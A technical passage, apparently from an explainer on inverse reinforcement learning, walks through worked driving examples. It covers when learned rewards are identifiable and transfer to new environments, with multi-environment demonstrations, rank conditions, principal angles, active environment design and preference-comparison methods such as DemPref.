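| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained on a constant maximum entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Trained on an earlier method's changing reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank reward closed 94 per cent of the gap between the old policy and the true reward in the first grid and 73 per cent in the second. In the grid with walls, both rival rewards did worse than keeping the old policy. These results support the assumption, but the true reward did consist of two features and the test had no sampling error, and neither condition is likely to hold with human drivers.

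### When the driver cares about the action

Drivers care about braking smoothly, so their reward depends on their actions as well as the states they reach. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h sees a red light. Braking gently slows the car to 25 km/h for a second and then to a stop, while braking hard stops it at once. The true reward is 1 for a second at 50 km/h, 0.5 for a second at 25 km/h and 0 at rest, with a penalty of 1.75 for hard braking. With γ = 0.5, gentle braking is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and hard braking 1 − 1.75 = −0.75. With λ = 1, the driver brakes gently 88 per cent of the time.

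If the reward depends only on speed, the extra second at 25 km/h must account for the difference of 2. The learned reward for that speed is therefore 4, which fits the braking perfectly. Suppose the engineer knows from another source that 50 km/h is worth 1 more than standing still. On an open road, the new car will then slow to 25 km/h and stay there, for a true return of 1.5 instead of 2.

More varied recordings would reveal the mistake. If the driver holds 50 km/h on open roads, no reward for speed alone can fit all the recordings. The truck scene allows a simpler check. Under a state-only reward, the driver must change lane behind the truck exactly as often as they keep lane on the clear road, since both actions lead to the clear road. If they change lane 56 per cent of the time in the first case and keep lane 68 per cent of the time in the second, they have a preference about changing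 lane itself, and no state-only reward fits.

Experiments show the same loss of fit. On a simulated half-cheetah, the policy that AIRL trained alongside a state-only reward scored 892 in Fu and colleagues' tests and 121 in Qureshi and colleagues' tests, compared with 1,840 and 1,826 for a state-action reward. Rewards for running robots usually include a penalty for using large forces, which a state-only reward can't represent. Qureshi and colleagues also attribute the disabled ant's disappointing score to this limitation, because the ant moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over. They list autonomous driving among the tasks that need rewards for actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about economics, where what people value usually depends on what they choose.

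However, a worse fit doesn't always mean worse transfer. The table shows Qureshi and colleagues' scores for the ant. The first column is for the policy each method trained on the healthy ant, and the second is for a new policy trained on the learned reward with the ant's front legs disabled.

| Reward | Healthy ant | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | 271 | 176 |
| AIRL, state and action | 646 | 46 |
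| Qureshi and colleagues' method | 641 | 348 |
| True reward | 935 | 433 |

AIRL's state-action reward worked more than twice as well as its state-only reward for imitating the healthy ant, but it was almost useless after the change. The state-only reward represented forces incorrectly but encoded less of the old dynamics. Choosing between them only by how well they fit the demonstrations would therefore select the one that transfers worse.

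Qureshi and colleagues' method did well on both. It lets the reward depend on the action but fixes the shaping function h as the state's "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. By Cao and colleagues' formula, this selects the one reward for which empowerment is the value function, at least if training matches the expert exactly. A driver's value function need not resemble empowerment, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

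A more cautious option is to keep the state-only reward and add only the action terms that the engineer has reason to expect, such as a fixed penalty for changing lane. In the truck scene, shares of 56 and 68 per cent correspond to log-odds of 0.25 and 0.75, which imply that the clear road's value is 1 higher than the truck's and that the penalty for changing lane is 0.25. The recordings therefore still identify the reward. A separate reward for every combination of state and action would bring back all the ambiguity.

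Adding the last action to the state description is a less safe way around the problem. The reward then formally depends only on the state, but rewarding the agent for having just braked is the same as rewarding braking one step late, so much of the shaping ambiguity can return.

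## Collecting demonstrations in more than one environment

Every restriction on the form of the reward assumes something about the driver. An engineer may be able to avoid these assumptions by recording the same driver under different dynamics. A wrong reward can fit the recordings from one environment perfectly, but it will usually predict the wrong behaviour in another.

In the two-state truck scene, the misleading shaped reward fits the original recordings as well as the true one, which is 1 on the clear road and 0 behind the truck. Suppose we also record the driver behind the polite truck, which moves over for cars behind it. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, an entropy-regularised driver changes lane behind this truck 38 per cent of the time under the true reward and 99 per cent of the time under the shaped one. A dozen or so recordings would be enough to tell which of the two rewards the driver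 follows.

The same recordings also recover the reward. Cao and colleagues' formula must give the same reward in both environments, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γE₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γE₂[v₂(s′)],

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. On the clear road, the dynamics and the driver's behaviour are the same in both, and these two equations force v₁ and v₂ to be equal. The equation for keeping lane behind the truck then becomes

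log 0.38 + 0.5v(truck) = log 0.62 + v(truck) − 0.5v(clear).

Since log(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5, the clear road's value is 1 higher than the truck's. Substituting this into the formula gives a reward that is 1 higher on the clear road, whatever the driver does there. We got the same answer earlier by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, but here we didn't need that assumption.

### Checking whether two environments are enough

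With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 100 equations. There are 40 unknowns, the 20 values in each of the two environments. The equations never determine the harmless constant, but they determine everything else if 39 of them are independent.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states this as a condition that an engineer can check before recording any demonstrations. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The engineer forms the block [I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ] for each action and stacks the blocks into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the truck scene the rank is 3, as required.

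The condition often holds. In the paper's tests on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid, one where the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.2 and one where they did so with probability 0.4. If the transition probabilities are only estimates, tiny errors can raise the rank and make the condition appear to hold when it doesn't. The paper therefore sets a margin for the estimated matrix. With 5 actions and γ = 0.9, its second-smallest singular value must be more than about 2.8 times the error in each transition matrix.

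Two drivers on the same road can also be enough if they share a reward but have different discount factors. This requires the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one driver. The truck scene meets that condition, but the delivery van that shuttles between its depot and two customers does not, so recording a patient and an impatient van driver would not help. The method also requires knowing both discount factors, and small errors in them can be serious.

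A second environment can have very different dynamics from the first and still reveal nothing more about the reward. Suppose the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever the agent does. Both environments leave exactly the same rewards indistinguishable. Demonstrations from a second environment help only if its dynamics change how the agent's actions affect what happens next.

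### Variables the driver can't influence

The paper also proves that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the state includes an exogenous variable. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state.

For example, a reward function could give a driver 5 extra points for every second of rain, or take 5 away. The driver can't affect how much it rains, so the driver behaves identically in both cases, in every environment. Demonstrations from more climates therefore can't show which of the two rewards the driver has.

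The demonstrations can't resolve this ambiguity because the car in them couldn't influence the weather. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the new car can't influence the weather either. It matters if the new car can choose between a wet coastal road and a dry inland one, since the weather around the car then depends on its actions.

An engineer usually needs a weaker condition for one particular new environment. The paper shows that every reward consistent with the first two environments gives an optimal policy in a third if and only if recording an expert there would add no information about the reward. The engineer can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

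In one test, an agent moved around a windy grid with 400 states, and its actions did not affect the wind direction. Demonstrations from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to learn a reward that worked under other distributions, even though they did not uniquely determine the reward. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

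Another test used a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. The rank for two environments was 552 instead of the required 799, which left 248 values free, including the constant. The learned reward nevertheless passed the check for a third environment with far more volatile productivity. The researchers could identify the reward exactly by combining demonstrations from two environments with the assumption that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

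### Why the rank condition isn't enough with finite data

All these results assume that the engineer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when this assumption fails, the learned reward can be the negative of the true one, as in the example mentioned earlier.

The example has two states, two actions, a discount factor γ of 0.9, and entropy-regularised experts with λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. Both actions therefore have the same value, and the expert picks each half the time. An expert with the negated reward would do the same.

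In the second environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition, but the expert's behaviour barely changes. With β = 0.05, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for an expert with the negative reward. In a hundred recordings of that choice, chance typically moves the share by five points. The experts in both environments therefore look nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward, and an IRL algorithm could easily return it.

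Now the engineer trains an agent in a third environment, where actions matter. In state 0, action 0 stays there and action 1 moves to state 1, which the agent then never leaves. Trained on the true reward, the agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. Trained on the negative reward, it stays with probability 0.96. The loss is about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, including the entropy bonus. (The third environment as printed in the paper gives a loss of only about 1.1. The version described here reproduces the 4.81, so the printed one presumably contains a slip.)

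### Principal angles

The rank condition is either met or not, so the paper replaces it with a measure of how different two environments are. In the truck scene, if we ignore the constant, each environment leaves one direction in which the reward can change without affecting behaviour. On the original road, such a change adds amounts in the proportions 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5 to the rewards for keeping lane behind the truck, changing lane behind the truck, keeping lane on the clear road and changing lane on the clear road. With the polite truck, the proportions are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The angle between these two four-dimensional directions is 37 degrees.

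With perfect data, demonstrations from the first environment narrow the reward down to one line and demonstrations from the second narrow it down to another, so the true reward is where the two lines cross. With finite data, each line becomes a band. The overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel, in which case a learned reward inside both bands can still be far from the true one.

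Larger problems have many invisible directions per environment, so there are many angles between the two sets. The first principal angle is the smallest between any direction from one set and any from the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is invisible in every environment, and the rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is above zero.

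The paper proves that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the policy trained on that reward in any environment loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants of the problem. With the polite truck, sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.1. Suppose instead that the truck moves over only 1 per cent of the time. The rank condition still holds, but the angle shrinks to about a third of a degree and the bound becomes roughly 11,000 times worse.

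A companion result shows that a reward learned from demonstrations in only one environment still works in a new one if the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. An engineer therefore wants training environments that differ from one another and a target environment that resembles at least one of them.

In practice, neither bound can certify a reward. The constants for an entropy-regularised expert include a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With five actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than λ, that factor alone is about 10¹⁷. The angles are more useful for comparing possible pairs of environments, as an experiment supports. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations each. As the wind got stronger, the second angle grew and the learned reward worked better,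 both under a south wind and in a windless grid with the effects of the actions swapped.

### Choosing the next environment

If environments differ in how much they reveal about the reward, an engineer should choose them deliberately. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that picks an environment, sees what the expert does there and then picks another. They distinguished ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the reward's scale or an added constant, from ambiguity that more experiments could remove. They assumed that the expert always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

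If the learner can impose any dynamics, it can use binary search, and the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Suppose the learner already knows the driver's best and worst states and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. It then offers the driver a choice between staying in some other state for ever and a lottery that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. A driver who takes the lottery values the other state at less than p. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards, so ten answers fix the reward to within a thousandth. The learner can ask about every state in the same experiment.

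Amin and Singh showed that, for a fixed list of available environments, a greedy algorithm that always picks the environment expected to reveal most about the reward function is close to the best possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they wrote with Nan Jiang in 2017, extends this work and also bounds the number of mistakes the learner can make when an adversary picks the tasks.

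Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's present beliefs would cost the most. Earlier active methods mostly asked about particular states in one fixed environment, whereas here the same state can appear under different dynamics. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward. For each environment T, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, and then it chooses the environment where even that policy has the highest regret:

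max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here V* is the best possible return under reward R, V is the return of policy π, and the expectation is over the candidate rewards.

To illustrate this with the motorway scene, we assume the speed, distance and left-lane rewards are equally likely and use the returns calculated earlier for each scene.

| Scene | Expected regret of changing lane | Expected regret of staying | Lower of the two |
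|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Left lane queuing at 60 km/h | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Truck in the left lane, right lane clear | 1.87 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The method would record the driver next to the queue. If the driver always acts optimally and stays in lane, the reward must be speed. If the driver joins the queue, the distance and left-lane rewards remain, and the method would next choose the scene with the truck in the left lane. It would never choose the original scene again, because all three rewards favour the same behaviour there. It would also ignore differences between rewards that affect no policy in any available environment, whereas a method that only tried to reduce uncertainty might use recordings to resolve them.

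Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this in a maze with three goals and several patches of lava, where the learner could move the obstacles. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learned reward showed all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, and some had no route to a goal.

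For larger problems, the researchers combined the idea with AIRL. The learned state-only reward is the same in all environments, but each environment has its own shaping function and policy. Separate estimates, one from each environment, replace the probabilities. The researchers built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 for testing by adding walls to a maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives results in the test environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. For the three AIRL methods, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in each environment.

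| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

With the hopper and the half-cheetah, using several environments helped, but choosing them carefully added nothing. In the maze, using several random environments worked no better than using one, but using carefully chosen environments worked much better. More demonstrations from a single maze didn't help AIRL much, as one would expect if the problem is ambiguity and not a shortage of data.

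On the swimmer, behaviour cloning beat every learned reward by a wide margin, and even beat the expert. The original swimming policy evidently worked well in all the altered bodies, so it didn't need retraining, and retraining on an imperfect reward made performance worse.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues found AIRL's estimates unstable.

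### Measuring what an environment would add

Villin and colleagues replaced expected regret with a measure of information that takes less computation and has a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ. An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour there. They measure this information as the curvature of the expert's best achievable value as the weights vary.

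In the left-lane problem, the original recordings contain information about the sum of the left-lane and faster-lane weights, but not their difference. On a road where the left lane is slower, the driver has to choose between the left lane and the faster lane, so the choice depends only on the difference. After a hundred of the original recordings, one recording from such a road adds far more information than another from the original road.

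The amount of information also depends on how decided the driver is. For a simple choice between two options, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. A choice that the driver makes 73 times in 100 gives 0.20, and one that the driver makes 99 times in 100 gives 0.01. The engineer therefore can't tell which environments are informative without already knowing something about the reward. This is why the method has two phases:

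1. In the warm-up phase, record the expert in each available environment in turn.
2. Fit the weights to all the recordings so far.
3. Use the fitted weights to estimate how much information each environment would add, relative to what the learner has already collected in the same directions.
4. Record the expert in the environment that would add most, then return to step 2.

Step 3 reuses policies that the fitting has already produced, so choosing an environment requires no extra training.

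Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst suboptimality across the available environments is at most of the order of

d* × d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations in each round, d_U is the number of directions that the environments can jointly identify, and d* is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. If the engineer simply keeps cycling through the environments, the proof gives the same expression with the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than identifiable directions.

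For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink as demonstrations accumulate. This term measures how strongly the best behaviour in that environment depends on directions that none of the available environments covers. If the left lane is faster on every road where the engineer can record, for example, the difference between the speed and left-lane weights is one of those directions. The engineer can then reduce the term only by adding a road where the left lane isn't faster.

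### The 2026 comparison

Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner could choose among 10 training environments and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst suboptimality. The test was demanding because the training environments were deterministic and the unseen ones were not.

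In the "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training environments. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were much more isolated than others. The table gives averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
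| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn (round-robin) | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

RIME is an imitation method that learns a single robust policy from experts in several environments.

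The most important result is that IRL did worse than cloning in both columns when each learned from one environment. The cloned policy at least repeated actions that had been sensible in the training environment. The learned reward contained shaping that no longer cancelled in the new environments, as happened with the car that weaves behind the polite truck. For an engineer who can record in only one environment and has no other way to resolve the ambiguity, learning a reward may therefore be worse than cloning.

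In the uniformly diverse sets, collecting demonstrations in several environments removed most of the problem. How the learner chose the environments made little difference, and the active method chose each about equally often. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling through all ten environments was only slightly better than cloning an expert in one of them, while the active method reduced the worst loss by more than a third compared with cycling. It mostly chose the environments most typical of the set and the most isolated one.

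These gains were absent from the control with equivalent training environments, so the multi-environment rewards were probably not just easier to train on.

The theory only partly explains these results. If the expert can reach every state, a single environment with 20 states and 5 actions already identifies at least 80 directions. This is far more than the number of environments, which was 10, so the guarantee for active choice was no better than the one for cycling. The best results also came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, using a third of the demonstrations for a warm-up raised the worst loss in the training environments by about 15 per cent. Villin and colleagues treat the warm-up as a precaution against poor early estimates that does little harm.

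The second principal angle did not reliably predict transfer here either. It averaged about 33 degrees between pairs of training environments in the arbitrarily diverse sets and only about 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets, yet rewards from the uniformly diverse sets transferred much better. The angle compares two environments at a time, and ten environments with only slight pairwise differences can presumably still cover most directions together.

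A second test used sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells and three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the suboptimality that cycling reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Cycling was at a disadvantage because 100 demonstrations allowed only one per maze, but active choice also did better with sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

The active method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An entropy-regularised expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells within reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded unsolvable mazes as a waste of demonstrations. Whether they are depends on the expert, because a simulated expert keeps wandering and so provides this information, but a person who realised that there was no way out might stop.

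Sometimes the engineer has to plan all the recordings in advance, for instance when booking a test track. Villin and colleagues tried this by computing the information as if the reward were zero everywhere. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best version scored 12.64, almost the same as the score from choosing along the way. In the mazes, planning ahead did worse than cycling through the environments, so it isn't a safe substitute for choosing along the way.

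### From simulated experts to drivers

The experts in all these experiments were computer programs, and in the 2026 tests they followed exactly the model of behaviour that the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert behaves as though they had a slightly different reward, or if the learner has λ slightly wrong, the bound grows by an amount proportional to the expert's suboptimality, and more demonstrations don't remove that error.

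Their experiments also gave the learner the right features, with a separate one for every combination of state and action. The problems were small enough to solve exactly. A car's speed and position vary continuously, and its engineer has to choose or learn the features. The AIRL version of environment design can handle continuous problems, but it has no guarantee, and its results were mixed.

When people give the demonstrations, the assumption that the reward stays the same also needs checking. A driver towing a caravan may leave larger gaps because the car takes longer to stop, which is a change in the dynamics, or because the caravan belongs to a friend, which is a change in the reward. The recordings provide some evidence about whether the reward changed. In the problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the 100 equations have at most 39 independent unknowns, so at least 61 relationships must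 hold if a single reward explains both sets of recordings. If these relationships fail by more than sampling error allows, either the driver's preferences have changed or the model of the driver is wrong.

A driver who has never towed a caravan will at first cut in too early or brake too late. An algorithm that assumes the driver understands the new dynamics will treat those mistakes as preferences. It would be better to let the driver practise and discard the first few trips, even though each additional environment then takes longer to record.

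## Asking people for more than demonstrations

If recording a driver in a second environment is too expensive or too dangerous, an engineer can keep to one environment and ask people which of two drives they prefer, what they would do in a particular situation, or what matters to them. Recordings of less skilled drivers can also help. Each source rules out different rewards, but most do little to rule out rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

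### Comparing two drives

Comparisons can include anything a simulator can produce, such as a crash or a minute stuck in the slower lane, while recorded demonstrations contain only the drives the driver chose to make. Comparisons can also show that people want a car to drive differently from how they drive. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people didn't want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they did themselves.

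Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to find roughly the right reward and comparisons to refine it. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector w of length at most one:

1. Start with all weight vectors equally likely. For each demonstration, multiply the probability of w by exp(β w·Φ), where Φ is the demonstration's feature totals and β is how reliable the demonstrator is.
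2. Find two trajectories whose comparison should reveal the most about w, and ask the person which is better.
3. Multiply the probability of each w by the chance that someone with those weights would give this answer. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one, and return to step 2.

Step 1 omits the term Z(w) from maximum entropy IRL, so it ignores the alternatives the person had. A feature that is high on every possible route will therefore look desirable, and the comparisons have to correct this.

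For step 3, the usual model gives the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B as

1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total reward. To see an update at work, suppose that the motorway recordings have left two candidates, the speed reward and the left-lane reward, each with probability 0.5. The engineer can ask the driver to compare changing lane with staying in any of three scenes, with the same values as before.

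| Scene | Chance of preferring to change, speed reward | Chance of preferring to change, left-lane reward | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Left lane queuing at 60 km/h | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Truck in the left lane, right lane clear | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The last column is the expected fall in the engineer's uncertainty, which starts at one bit. Asking about the original scene would not reduce it, because both rewards predict the same answers. The engineer asks about the third scene, and the driver prefers to stay. That answer had probability 0.94 under the speed reward and 0.27 under the left-lane reward, so the rewards' new probabilities are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.94 to 0.5 × 0.27, which gives 0.78 and 0.22. If the driver gives the same answer again, the probability of the speed reward rises to 0.92.

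### Experiments with comparisons

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in a simple motorway simulator with a simulated person. The features were speed, heading, distance from the lane's centre and distance from other vehicles. Starting from one demonstration, the method got as close to the true weights after 10 comparisons as comparisons alone did after 30. Three demonstrations were better than one only for about the first 10 comparisons. On a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three were worse than one because they led the method to assign too much probability to the wrong weights.

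Asking people to rank three trajectories led to faster learning than asking them to pick only the best one. Keeping their own demonstration among the options also helped, most of all when that demonstration was poor.

The driving test measured only the angle between the learned and true weights, so the evidence about new policies comes from the user study. In that study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the arm twice, once using ordinary Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues then trained new policies on both rewards and tested them with a different layout. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better (p = 0.02).

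With IRL alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did no harm in the training layout, but in one test layout the block was closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. This looks like ambiguity that mattered only once the layout changed. However, many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so some of DemPref's advantage probably came from relying less on bad demonstrations.

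Participants also complained about waiting, since each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, reduce the wait by choosing ten comparisons at once. The ten most informative comparisons would often be nearly identical, so their main method also favours variety. For two comparisons with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, it gives the pair a score of q₁²q₂²(1 − s²), which is close to zero when the two are almost the same. Their tests included the motorway simulator, but again they judged the learned reward directly instead of training a policy on it.

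In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let the car ask questions while it drives. It asks the person to choose between two actions, such as speeding up and moving left, but only if the answer is valuable enough. In the third scene above, if the car doesn't ask, its best option is to stay, which has an expected value of (10 + 8)/2 = 9. If it asks before acting, its expected value rises to 9.29, so the question is worth 0.29. In the original scene the question is worth nothing, because the car should change lane under either reward.

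One test simulated highway drivers who differed in their preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. The method asked fewer questions than two simpler ways of choosing them, and scored higher. People who tried it also preferred its questions and driving. However, the car had already trained on a range of possible rewards, so the questions only had to establish which of these applied.

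### Whether people judge the outcome or the decisions

The update above assumes that people compare the total reward collected within the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model. They prove that even unlimited answers of this kind can fail to determine the best policy, in three cases:

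- **People never make mistakes.** Suppose a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal chance, and the safe option pays 0. People will prefer a clip of winning to the safe clip, and the safe clip to a clip of losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Occasional mistakes would help, as they do in demonstrations.
- **Trips can end at different times.** Adding a constant to the reward can then change the best policy, but it adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so no answer changes.
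- **Each clip lasts one step.** The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, although it can change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with the better decisions. They measure a clip's regret by adding up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where V* and Q* are the values under the best policy. Their example compares two clips of a car near a wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second, which has the lower regret.

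Under the regret model, unlimited answers are provably enough to identify the best policies. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so clips with only optimal actions rank highest in the comparisons, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Knox and colleagues also asked people recruited online to compare clips of a simple delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the partial-return model did, and its learned rewards led to better policies.

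This guarantee covers only the original environment. Potential shaping leaves every clip's regret unchanged. In the two-state truck scene, where the worse action always has a regret of 0.5, someone who judges by regret will therefore give the same answers under the true and the shaped reward. Someone who judges by partial return will answer differently when choosing between a second of keeping lane on the clear road and a second of changing lane behind the truck. They would prefer the first clip 73 per cent of the time under the true rewards, which are 1 and 0, but only 5 per cent of the time under the shaped rewards, which are −1 and 2.

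The worst outcome occurs when people judge clips by regret but the engineer assumes they judge by partial return. With one-second clips, the engineer will learn a reward of 0 for the better action in each state and −0.5 for the worse one. This reward trains the right policy on the original road. But if the truck starts moving over for cars behind it, the reward is still −0.5 for keeping lane and 0 for changing lane, so the car keeps changing lanes behind the truck forever.

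Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the interface can influence which they do. An engineer who wants the reward to transfer should therefore ask people to judge only what happens in the clip, and should include pairs with different starting and final states. Comparing whole trips from the same starting point is less useful for transfer, because shaping cancels over a whole trip. It does solve the second problem in the list, since the trips can differ in length.

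Asking people to compare clips can also resolve an ambiguity that no amount of behaviour can. A driver who brakes on ice may stop or slide, so the decision to brake depends only on the average of the rewards for those two outcomes. If people judge clips by outcome, their choice between a clip of the car stopping and one of it sliding will show which outcome they prefer. If they judge by regret, they will be indifferent, because the driver made the same decision in both clips.

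All this matters most when a neural network represents the reward. A few fixed features, as in DemPref, can't represent most shaped versions of the reward.

### Asking what to do in a chosen situation

An engineer can also put the driver in a particular situation and ask what to do. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the situation where the car's current policy might fall furthest short of the best one. They sample many rewards in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations, and train a policy on the most probable one. For each state, they compute the policy's regret under every sampled reward and take the 95th percentile, called the value at risk. They then ask the driver what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, update the probabilities and repeat until the value at risk is below a chosen limit in every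 state.

Suppose the speed reward has probability 0.9 and the left-lane reward 0.1. When traffic is queuing in the left lane, the car stays where it is, which has a regret of 1 if the left-lane reward is correct. The average regret is 0.1, but the value at risk is 1, so this scene is worth asking about. In the original scene, the average regret and the value at risk are both zero.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a simulated three-lane highway, giving the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard. As they added demonstrations, the method's questions shifted to rarer situations that the recordings hadn't covered. They report no driving scores for this task, so the experiment shows only that the questions look sensible.

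The numerical results come from other tasks. In one small grid, choosing states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero. In a table-setting task with simulated demonstrators, asking about the riskiest layouts rather than random ones led to smaller placement errors on 200 test layouts.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule can lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. A state may look risky because of a decision that comes much later in the drive, and asking about that decision would be more useful. Under another earlier rule, the learner asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random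 there. The learner therefore kept asking about the jail and learned nothing useful.

The PAC-EIG rule requests demonstrations where they should reveal most about the policy's mistakes. For each state and alternative action, it classifies the policy's choice as correct, nearly correct or wrong, and computes how much a demonstration would reduce uncertainty about these labels. This gives the first guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with experts who make mistakes. Until a policy is good enough, some request must yield at least a minimum amount of information. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the requests must eventually end.

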